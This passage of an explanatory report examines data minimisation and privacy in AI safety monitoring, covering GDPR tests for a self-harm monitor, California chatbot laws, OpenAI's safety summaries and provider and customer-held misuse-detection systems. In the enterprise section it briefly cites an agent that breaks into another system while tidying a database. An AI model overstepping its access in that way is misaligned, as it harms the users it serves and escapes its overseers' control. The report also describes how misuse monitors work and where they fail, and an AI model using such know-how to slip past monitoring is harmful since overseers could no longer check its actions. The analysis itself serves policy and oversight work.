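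| Case | Access logs | Deletion deadlines | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp | Little help, since the company chose to share the data | Little help, since it shared data while still using it | None limited what the recipients could do |
| Crisis Text Line | Little help, since the board had approved the access | A smaller archive for Loris to use | In place, but one person ran both sides |
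| OpenAI's contractors | Useful against snooping, but the reading itself is authorised | Fewer old chats to draw on | Can forbid contractors to copy or repeat what they read |
| *New York Times* lawsuit | Can limit who sees the preserved chats | The court suspended them | Can't override a court order |
| Character.AI | No control over what a new owner does | Much less to sell | The two sides disagree about what the privacy policy allows |

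Access logs are the least useful safeguard here, because in all five cases someone with the authority to approve the use had approved or ordered it. Logs can still catch an employee who looks up an ex-girlfriend, which is a real danger.

Deletion is the strongest protection, because nobody can sell, license or subpoena a record that no longer exists, whoever controls the company by then. The preservation order limited OpenAI's ability to delete chats, but it couldn't bring back those already erased. Safety data tends to be kept the longest. Anthropic, for example, keeps flagged chats and their safety scores for years, long after it would have removed an ordinary chat that the user deleted. There are good reasons for this, such as spotting repeat offenders, but it exposes the most sensitive part of the archive to lawsuits and bankruptcies for the longest time.

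Contracts can protect intimate data if the other party is independent and has something to lose. Shout, a British helpline, used Crisis Text Line's software and shared anonymised data with it. Their agreement allowed Crisis Text Line to use the data only to provide and improve the technology for Shout's service. Both organisations told the BBC that none of it went to Loris. Over the same period, Crisis Text Line's American texters had only a promise on a website, and the charity deleted that promise.

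A regulator's order is harder to escape. When the FTC announced the BetterHelp settlement, a company could be fined up to $50,120 for each violation of a final order. But the BetterHelp order became final nearly six years after August 2017, when the earliest customers covered by the refunds signed up. Chatbot users are in much the same position as the American texters. They can't negotiate a contract like Shout's, and when Character.AI put their conversations up for auction, they had to hope that a state attorney general would object in time.

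## How data minimisation limits what a monitor may use

A record that a company never makes can't end up in a lawsuit or a bankruptcy sale. European law turns this idea into the principle of data minimisation, under which a safety monitor may read old chats only if the company can show that the monitor needs them. Other laws now push companies to look harder for users in danger, which usually means reading more.

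### What Article 5 requires

Data minimisation is a principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The article's purpose limitation rule allows companies to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Minimisation follows from this rule, because the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

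What a monitor may use therefore depends heavily on how the company words its purpose. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* that "improving user experience" is generally too vague. "Safety" is arguably too vague as well, since it covers everything from suicide to spam, and almost any fact about a person might help detect one of them. "Detecting a current risk of suicide in order to show a helpline" is much better, because someone can check whether a fact is relevant to it. An overdose last spring is relevant, while a request for help with a cover letter usually isn't.

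A company needs a separate justification for each purpose it uses data for. If it keeps a note about self-harm to make replies safer, it needs another justification to use the note to train a model. Christakis recommends that companies separate safety, analytics and training in their settings and disclosures, which would make such reuse easier to notice.

Biega and colleagues point out that data minimisation can require a company to process more data, especially for under-represented groups, because the data must be "adequate". A monitor that reads only single messages and repeatedly flags novelists as people in crisis may be breaching the principle by reading too little.

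The EU's Court of Justice applied data minimisation in a 2024 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. It ruled that a company may not combine and analyse all the personal data it holds about someone for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. Preventing suicide is a far better reason than advertising, so a court would probably let a monitor use more data. But a monitor that reads every chat on every subject, with no cut-off date, also has no limit on time or type of data.

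### A self-harm monitor that reads six months of chats

Suppose a company runs a self-harm monitor on its adult users in the EU. Whenever a user starts a conversation, the monitor reads their last six months of chats and produces a risk score. The user sees a helpline banner if the score is high, and a reviewer receives the chats if it is very high.

The company first needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for processing personal data. Consent is awkward because users must be free to refuse, and those who hide their thoughts from everyone may be the most likely to refuse. The "vital interests" basis fits calling an ambulance for one person better than searching millions of conversation histories to find that person. The company would most likely rely on the "legitimate interests" basis.

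A monitor that relies on legitimate interests would face the same test that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies to web scraping for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the company needs a lawful, real and precisely defined interest. It must show necessity, meaning that no less intrusive option would work equally well. Its interest must also outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned, which is the proportionality requirement.

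Preventing suicide easily qualifies as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the company would have to compare six months of chats with one month, one week, or the current conversation. If one month works equally well, the company may not use the other five. But if six months of chats reveal even a few more people in danger, the dispute moves to proportionality, meaning whether finding those people justifies reading everyone else's history. It could be justified for a banner that only the user sees, but this is much less likely for a system that sends months of chats to an employee.

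Health data is the biggest obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, sex life and some other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly is also covered. A suicide-risk score is therefore almost certainly health data, even if the user never mentioned an illness.

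The possible exceptions fit badly:

- Explicit consent works, but the monitor then misses everyone who declines.
- Vital interests count only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which few people typing to a chatbot are.
- The exception for healthcare requires a professional bound by secrecy.
- Substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company can't invoke it on its own initiative.

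This problem remains even if the monitor reads only the current conversation. A European or national law that authorised self-harm monitoring and limited what the monitor may read and store would solve it more cleanly than adding a paragraph to the terms of service.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline banner probably has no such effect, but a ban might, and a report to the police very likely would. A company can have a person make those decisions, but that person must do more than approve the monitor's score. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 thus gives companies a reason to have people read conversations, which data minimisation discourages. Reserving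 human review for the most serious outcomes partly satisfies both requirements.

Before it switches the monitor on, the company also has to carry out an impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for high-risk uses such as processing health data on a large scale. The assessment has to cover necessity, proportionality, the risks to users and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring. A comparison of what each extra month of chats adds would belong in the assessment. But the GDPR doesn't require the company to publish the assessment, so users may never see the comparison.

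On today's evidence, the six-month monitor would probably fail. A monitor that reads only the current conversation and shows a banner has a much better chance of passing, provided the company finds a valid exception for health data.

European regulators accept some monitoring. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) tells users of GPT@EC, the European Commission's in-house AI tool, that a safety scanner checks both their prompts and the replies. This is a weak precedent for reading months of private chats, because people confide much less in an office tool than in a chatbot they use at home.

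Regulators have also penalised a chatbot company partly for knowing too little about its users. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for failing to identify a proper legal basis for using people's data and having no system to check their age. In the US, the FTC opened an inquiry that year and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and what they do with the personal information in chats.

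The European rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a position on amendments, which still had to be negotiated. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data.

### Laws that push companies to look for danger

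California has gone furthest in requiring chatbot companies to respond to users at risk. It passed two laws on companion chatbots, SB 243 in 2025 and SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in 2026. Both define a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

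| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What pushes towards more data | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with yearly reports due from July 2027 | A duty to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Reports to the state may not contain personal information |
| Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026, with most duties due from July 2027 | Age checks, a crisis protocol for children and three years' storage of some chats | A ban on selling children's data, and limits on other uses |
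| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT designated in August 2026, with the extra duties due by January 2027 | A duty to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' well-being | The same assessment has to cover fundamental rights |

An operator can comply with SB 243 using little data. Under LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the duty to show crisis services applies when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", which a monitor can look for in the current conversation. The yearly report must include the number of referrals, and a counter is enough to track that.

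The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may nevertheless keep chat logs and make sensitive inferences to comply. It notes that SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation without defining them. Injured users can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to keep everything in case it later has to prove that its method worked, so the pressure to store chats comes more from fear of lawsuits than from the law's text. New York's law similarly requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm, which leaves companies unsure how much is enough.

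Adam's Law has much more explicit rules, both limiting and allowing the use of earlier conversations. It turns off a chatbot's memory of them by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If a 15-year-old who mentioned an eating disorder three weeks ago now asks about fasting, a monitor could still use the earlier remark. The law doesn't specify how a company should decide what is necessary.

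If the company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Once it has notified a parent, or knows that the chats led to a child's death or serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. Grieving families need this evidence, but the rule preserves the chats that a child would most want deleted. Connecting the child to a crisis line without telling a parent doesn't seem to trigger the storage rule.

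The law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone. The second option requires no age data, but it would limit adults to two hours of chatting a day, so few companies are likely to take it. Eichen and Leong report that where an app store can't supply the user's age, proposed state regulations would accept facial analysis or an ID but not the user's own statement. A law that protects children's data will therefore probably lead companies to collect more data about adults.

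The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation doesn't settle how far the DSA covers ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU but which many conversations don't use. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment.

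Even then, the DSA wouldn't require OpenAI to scan every chat, because it forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on the services it covers. OpenAI could cite risks to well-being as a reason to monitor more, but it would also have to assess how that monitoring affects users' privacy.

The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a lawful basis only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. A company that California law requires to monitor users there therefore still needs a separate lawful basis for monitoring users in Dublin.

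### Health-privacy law in the United States

US law protects a patient's suicidal thoughts much more strongly in a psychiatrist's records than in an AI chat. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle data on their behalf. Its "minimum necessary" standard is a form of data minimisation, but it doesn't apply to a provider's disclosures for treatment.

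HIPAA normally doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone uses at home, no matter how much the person reveals about their health. It would apply if a hospital used the same model to summarise patients' records.

The FTC can act when a company breaks its promises, as it did against BetterHelp, but this gives companies a reason to promise very little. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health facts that a company infers, and generally requires consent to collect health data beyond what the company needs to provide something the consumer has asked for. A monitor there might need separate consent to compute a suicide-risk score for a user who asked only for a recipe. An American's protection therefore depends on their state and on who runs the chatbot, and hardly at all on how sensitive the conversation was.

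### Turning the principle into a measurement

All these laws rely on the word "necessary", and none gives a way to calculate it. Biega and colleagues propose one for services that recommend films or places. They tie the purpose to a performance measure, then look for the least data that keeps performance close to what the service achieves with everything. Adapted to a safety monitor, their definition uses these symbols:

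- *u* is one user.
- *F* is all the data about that user that the company could give the monitor.
- *S* is a smaller selection from *F*, and *k* is its size.
- *q(u, F)* and *q(u, S)* are the monitor's accuracy for that user with all the data and with the selection.
- *λ* (lambda) is the tolerance, or the largest loss of accuracy that someone is willing to accept.

The loss for one user is *q(u, F) − q(u, S)*. Biega and colleagues define two versions of minimisation:

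- Limit on the average loss: choose the smallest *k* for which the average of *q(u, F) − q(u, S)* over all users is at most *λ*.
- Limit on each user's loss: choose the smallest *k* for which *q(u, F) − q(u, S)* is at most *λ* for every user.

The second version is stricter because if nobody loses more than *λ*, the average can't exceed *λ* either, but the average can stay below *λ* even when a few people lose almost everything.

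This happened in their tests on film ratings. One algorithm predicted ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5, with a typical error of 0.82 when it used all of a user's available ratings. When it used only one rating, chosen at random, about 99% of the data was withheld, but the error rose only to 0.88. Nearly all the data was unnecessary on average, but predictions for some individuals became substantially worse without it.

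The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. When the same algorithm was given only a user's favourite films, its error rose from 0.89 with one film to 1.00 with fifteen, because the extra films skewed the data further. A monitor that keeps only a user's worst moments could misjudge the user in a similar way.

The film system needed so little data about each person partly because it had learned from other users' complete ratings. A monitor would probably also need some people's full histories for training and testing, even if it later read very little about everyone else. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) treats minimising the data a system uses for each person and minimising its training data as separate problems. A company could solve the training data problem for a monitor by paying volunteers for their histories.

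### What language models need to know

Language models may need fewer personal details than users give them. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) tested this on real prompts that each contained at least three such details. The method could keep each detail, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it. It started from the most heavily censored version and restored details step by step until another model judged the answer as good as the answer to the original prompt.

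GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, could do without only 19.3%. Companies that monitor chats with small, cheap models may therefore need to use more personal information to reach the same quality.

The method checks each prompt separately, so it is closer to limiting each user's loss than to limiting the average loss. But it measures whether a chatbot still gives a good answer, which is a different task from spotting danger. A chatbot can improve a letter to a landlord without knowing that the writer has stopped taking antidepressants, but that may be the most important detail in the letter for a self-harm monitor.

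Companies can't just ask a model which details it needs. When Zhou and colleagues had models predict this without the search, they did poorly and tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them. The search has to see the full prompt to find out how much of it is unnecessary, so a company that ran it on every user would still read every prompt in full. It makes more sense to run the search once on volunteers' chats and apply the result to everyone else.

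### Choosing between four levels of context

An invented example shows how the calculation would work for the self-harm monitor. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users are in danger. Of these, 900 show some sign of it in the current conversation. The other 100 revealed it only in an older chat and are now asking something that looks harmless, such as how long a person can safely fast.

| What the monitor reads | People in danger missed (of 1,000) | Missed among the 100 with only an older sign | False alarms (of 99,000) | Words read per user |
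|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 455 | 95 | 2,970 | 50 |
| The current conversation | 180 | 90 | 990 | 1,000 |
| One month of chats | 141 | 60 | 1,188 | 10,000 |
| Six months of chats | 92 | 20 | 1,980 | 60,000 |

False alarms fall when a monitor reads the whole conversation, because the context clears up many ambiguous messages. They rise again when it also reads older chats, because some people who were in danger months ago have recovered. Real monitors might behave differently, but in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a profile built from old chats added many more high-risk ratings than it removed.

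If accuracy is measured by sensitivity and the limit on average loss is 10 percentage points, data minimisation restricts the monitor to the current conversation. The monitor catches 90.8% of the people in danger with six months of chats and 82% with the current conversation alone, a loss of 8.8 points. With a single message it catches only 54.5%, a loss well over the limit. The company therefore reads 1,000 words per user instead of 60,000.

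This is an excellent result for the 900 people who show a sign now, because their detection rate falls by only 2 percentage points. For the other 100, it falls by 70 points, because the monitor catches 10 of them instead of 80. Even with one month of chats, their rate would fall by 40 points. If no group's rate may fall by more than 10 points, only the six-month monitor meets that limit, and the company has to read everyone's history for the sake of one user in a thousand.

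Having software read another 59,000 words from each of 100,000 users would find 88 more people than the conversation alone. It would also raise 990 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra person found. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is worth it, but they couldn't weigh the trade-off if the company published only an average.

The choice of accuracy measure can obscure a monitor's failures even more than averaging does. If a company counted every correct verdict, including those on harmless users, the single-message monitor would score 96.6% and the six-month monitor 97.9%. A company allowed to lose up to 2 points of accuracy could use the single-message monitor, although it misses about five times as many people in danger as the six-month monitor.

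A strict limit on each user's loss is also hard to apply to a monitor. A film service can measure its error for one person because that person rates dozens of films, but most chatbot users never have a crisis, and those who do may have only one. Companies can therefore measure the loss only for groups, such as teenagers, people who write in a second language, or people whose only warning sign is in an old chat. They need to know who belongs to each group, which is another reason to test on volunteers.

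The result also depends on the options tested, and the table compares only lengths of history. A monitor might catch most of the 100 people using a note of a few dozen words about a past disclosure, though software would still have to read each chat once to write the note. The smallest *k* isn't always the least intrusive, since one line about an abortion can expose someone more than a year of recipes would. A sensible measure of size would give sensitive facts more weight.

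### Who decides how much loss is acceptable

No experiment can determine *λ*, because it reflects a judgment about how many histories it is acceptable to read to avoid missing one person. Under the GDPR, the company makes this decision first, but it must be able to demonstrate that it complied with Article 5, and regulators and courts can overrule it. A company could set *λ* without stating it, by choosing how much history to give its monitor.

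The company has its own interest in how much performance a monitor may lose by using less data. It will accept little loss and want a lot of data if it fears lawsuits over missed cases, but it will accept more loss and prefer short texts if it wants to save on computing. Neither motive has much to do with what users would choose. Clinicians know more about the harm of missing someone, and people who have been suicidal know what it's like both to be missed and to have someone read their worst thoughts. A regulator could consult both groups, set a maximum loss for the most vulnerable users, and require companies to publish how their monitors perform against that limit.

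Adam's Law may bring some outside scrutiny. It requires independent audits by 2029 of large companies that let children use their companion chatbots, and the auditors must examine both the safety measures and the limits on data use. The full reports will be confidential, but companies must publish a summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's designation in Europe will let approved researchers request data to judge whether OpenAI's measures against systemic risks are adequate. If someone asks for them, either route could produce the comparisons that users and regulators lack.

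### Why nobody can do the calculation yet

The formula requires *q(u, S)*, the accuracy with each smaller selection of data, which no published study provides for user profiles. Kempermann and colleagues tested only complete profiles, as did Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, and neither study had independent labels. Their results therefore can't establish how accurate a monitor would be or which individual facts it could do without.

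Testing every combination of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles would take 16,384 runs, but researchers wouldn't need to run them all. Zhou and colleagues first try removing each detail by itself or making it vaguer, and always keep it unchanged if neither works for the model. They then remove as many of the other details as possible and restore them one step at a time. This order matters when facts overlap, as age and school year do, because researchers who removed only one fact at a time could wrongly conclude that both were unnecessary.

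Researchers would also have to report the results separately for the people who could be harmed most, since averaging would repeat the mistake in the example. Until someone does this work, a company that gives its monitor six months of chats can't cite public evidence that one month wouldn't be enough, and under the GDPR the burden of proof is on the company.

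## Ways to monitor with less exposure

A self-harm monitor may need six months of chats, but employees don't have to be able to read them. A company can carry a short note forward instead of old conversations, leave the archive with the customer, or let software read everything and release only an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic between them introduced all three methods in 2026, but offered the last two only to businesses.

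### What a safety summary carries forward

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about something worrying in an earlier chat, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If a later request raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take those notes into account and try to calm the situation, withhold a harmful detail or suggest help.

OpenAI limits the summaries to rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context may matter and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The announcement doesn't include the resulting rules. OpenAI says it will keep the summaries for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

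A summary of a few lines reveals less than a transcript, but the original chat normally stays in the user's history, so the summary adds a record instead of replacing one.

OpenAI promises not to use the summaries for general personalisation or as long-term memory. This limit is useful because contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies could already see a summary of the user's memories that OpenAI had made for another purpose.

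The announcement mentions no way for users to see, correct or delete a safety summary, and it doesn't say whether deleting a chat also deletes the summary based on it. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factuality, so users need a way to correct them. People in the EU can request a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, but they would first have to suspect that a summary exists.

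The one decent argument against showing the summaries prominently in the app is that a woman whose violent husband checks her phone would be safer if it didn't display a summary of her state of mind. OpenAI could put the summaries behind a password, which would protect her and still let other users correct mistakes.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test cases, before and after the changes.

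| Where the earlier warning sign was | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| In the same long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| In another conversation (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, "50% better" could mean going from 20 to 30 safe replies per 100, or from 60 to 90, and the second product would be far safer.

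The summaries probably didn't cause the improvement in the first row, because the warning sign there is in the same chat and a note from another chat isn't needed. OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT to give more weight to context, which may explain some of the improvement in the second row. Running the retrained model on the same test cases with and without the summaries would separate the two effects.

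OpenAI compared replies to everyday chats with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. The feature therefore doesn't seem to make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people. But a test on everyday chats would reveal little about the users with the most to lose, such as someone who recovered from a crisis in spring and still gets wary answers to harmless questions in summer.

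OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. Summaries would then focus less on a user's wellbeing and more on suspected wrongdoing, which would give users a stronger claim to see them but also give the company more reason to hide them.

### Thirty days of business data

Businesses that use a model through an API, the interface their own software uses to send it requests, could get much stronger privacy protection than ChatGPT's ordinary users. The strongest version is zero data retention, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines as storing no prompts or responses after the reply is returned to the customer. A monitor could still check each request as it passed through, but could not keep it afterwards.

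AI companies may still keep some data under "zero data retention" agreements. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years. According to its API documentation, OpenAI may keep encrypted traces of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses that wanted to use them had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and replies. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the data stays with the cloud provider, and elsewhere Anthropic generally holds it.

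Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as state espionage or a data extortion campaign, only shows up across many requests, because each request can look harmless by itself. Anthropic later added that criminals sometimes use a legitimate customer's stolen credentials, which is hard to notice without knowing that customer's normal activity.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags any of it, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

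Anthropic's argument shows that a monitor has to retain some information, but not that it must keep the full text, that Anthropic must be the one to store it, or that 30 days is the right period. Data minimisation would call for comparing 30 days with seven or fourteen, but Anthropic's help page doesn't make that comparison.

The rule put off some business customers, according to The Stack. Many work in regulated industries, and a hospital or law firm can't casually let another company hold confidential information about its patients or clients.

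### Two ways to leave the data with the customer

OpenAI made its competing offer on 19 August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI complains, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. But OpenAI accepted the reason for keeping it, which is that a monitor needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

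OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and replies go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems read related requests together and look for dangerous patterns.
3. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
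4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to show OpenAI the text, for example in an appeal.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, twelve weeks after the 30-day rule took effect. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials, and the flags go to the customer's own staff.

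Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag comes as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team gets the case from its cloud storage or through an API and looks up the underlying text itself. Some cases are about the AI's behavior, not the user's. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy a database and it breaks into another system to do so, the user may have done nothing wrong.

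| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Prompts and replies to the most capable models | Prompts and replies from related requests | A rolling window of prompts and replies |
| Where it is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's cloud account |
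| Who can read it | Approved reviewers, after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What leaves the monitor | A flag that can open the text to Anthropic | A full alert to the customer, and its category and severity to OpenAI | A Safety Case for the customer, without the text |
| What can still go wrong | A leak, a lawsuit or a new use during storage | OpenAI acts on an alert it can't check | The customer ignores the flag, or is itself the culprit |

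In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert. By 1 September, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's position.

Both systems have since become available, with conditions. OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API documentation now cites the white paper and lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option. Customers need OpenAI's approval and have to set up the storage themselves. Anthropic's system was in public beta by 25 November on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring,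 so the data stays in the provider's environment.

Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the safeguards reach them (*Anthropic's Covered Models*). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that detection requires storage. Anthropic evidently considers the risk tolerable for some businesses, at least for a few months, though it still checks their requests as they arrive and can withdraw the arrangement.

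### The small print

According to its documentation, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a model from particular customers, with advance written notice. The documentation describes two substitutes. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reviews it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

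These exceptions are reasonable, since a provider that suspects a customer of planning a cyberattack can hardly leave all the evidence with that customer. But the exceptions make the promise conditional, and OpenAI sends the notice to the customer, such as a hospital, rather than to the patients whose secrets are in the prompts.

A business that uses Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can separately switch on storage in its own cloud, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. So a patient who learns that a hospital uses the safeguards doesn't know whether an Anthropic reviewer could read their record.

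Images are another exception. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for a person to review even under zero data retention. Few people would object to that in principle, but the classifier can make mistakes, and then a stranger may look at a photograph that a parent took to show a paediatrician.

### An alert is still information

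OpenAI and Anthropic cannot claim that these systems reveal nothing about the customer. An alert reading "Biological weapons, high severity" would reveal almost nothing about any one person at a bank with 200,000 employees, but at a start-up with two founders it would nearly identify the person who triggered it.

An alert without the text is also hard to check. OpenAI can restrict an account based on a category and a severity level, but its employees can't open the chat to see whether the classifier misunderstood a vaccine researcher. The researcher's employer can appeal, but its best evidence is the text it was trying to keep private, so even a company with a strong case may drop the appeal or give up its privacy. Anthropic concedes that human reviewers help by clearing false alarms, and its solution is to have the customer provide the reviewer.

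This works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief uses an employee's password, but badly when the customer's managers are behind the misuse, since they would receive the warning. The eligibility checks at both companies probably keep out most such customers, though they can't exclude a respectable business with one corrupt department.

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify. A customer can verify part of it, because its own storage logs can record when the provider's software opens a file. It can also revoke the software's access to the keys. But the software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, and the customer's logs don't show what it does with the text after that or exactly what it sends back to the provider. An independent auditor could inspect the code and compare the signals it sends with the ones the provider has described. Large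 customers could demand such an audit in their contracts, but the people they serve would have to rely on what those customers tell them.

### When the customer is an employer

The "customer" in all these announcements is an organisation. The person typing may be an employee, a patient or a student, and storing the archive in the organisation's account gives them no extra privacy from the organisation. Suppose an office worker asks the company's Claude account whether her diabetes could count as a disability in a dispute with her manager. Under the 30-day rule, a stranger at Anthropic might read the chat if it is flagged. With customer-held storage, a colleague in the company's security team could read it, flagged or not.

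The colleague is a more dangerous reader for her than an Anthropic reviewer, who will never decide on her promotion. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient of her information has changed, so a safeguard that protects a bank's secrets very well can still be bad for its employees' privacy.

This problem existed before customer-held storage. An organisation using Claude can already set how long claude.ai chats are kept and access them through the Compliance API. Anthropic keeps that API's activity log for six years. It also keeps transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines for six years, unless the organisation sets another period or uses zero data retention. Employers in many industries also have legal duties to keep business records.

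The new safeguards are mainly for detecting cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and a security team doesn't need to browse chats about diabetes for that. The employer could restrict access to conversations named in a Safety Case, require a second person's approval each time someone opens one, and tell employees about both rules. Anthropic lets customers set their own access policies and audit logging, so each employer decides whether to do this.

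A business that stores prompts for the monitor builds an archive it may not have had before. Gogia similarly says that zero retention moves investigations to the customer but does not eliminate them. Lawyers who might once have asked OpenAI for the chats can ask the customer instead.

### Why ordinary users don't get this

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which zero data retention never covered either. Anthropic also leaves out its consumer plans, saying in its explanation of the 30-day rule that they are "unaffected" because it already stores their chats. Neither company's announcement gives a reason for treating consumers differently.

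One good reason is that a private person has no security team. A bank can investigate a flag about an employee, but a flag about planned violence is useless if it goes only to the person planning it. Many consumers also want to keep and reread their history, which rules out storing nothing.

Neither point explains why the company's staff must be able to open everyone else's chats. OpenAI was developing storage that its software can search for patterns even though its staff lack the keys. It could presumably build something similar for ChatGPT, with the keys on users' devices. That would be enough when the user is in danger, because the monitor could show a helpline banner or make the reply more careful without telling anyone. If other people are in danger, the system could release a single flagged conversation to a reviewer and record the release in a log that the user can eventually see.

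Under such a design, a user who lost every device could lose years of chats, and nobody could read a suicidal user's messages and call an ambulance. It would also prevent contractors from reading real conversations to improve ChatGPT's replies, which gives the company a commercial reason not to build it.

Large customers' bargaining power probably explains a good deal too. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The Help Net Security article *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a group of financial firms' security chiefs. He said eight of its members had defined who holds the keys and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Individual subscribers who pay $20 a month can cancel, but nobody asked them to help define those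 conditions.

### Checks on the phone and in sealed processors

Other techniques could protect consumers as well as businesses. They differ most in whether the company can still reach one particular person.

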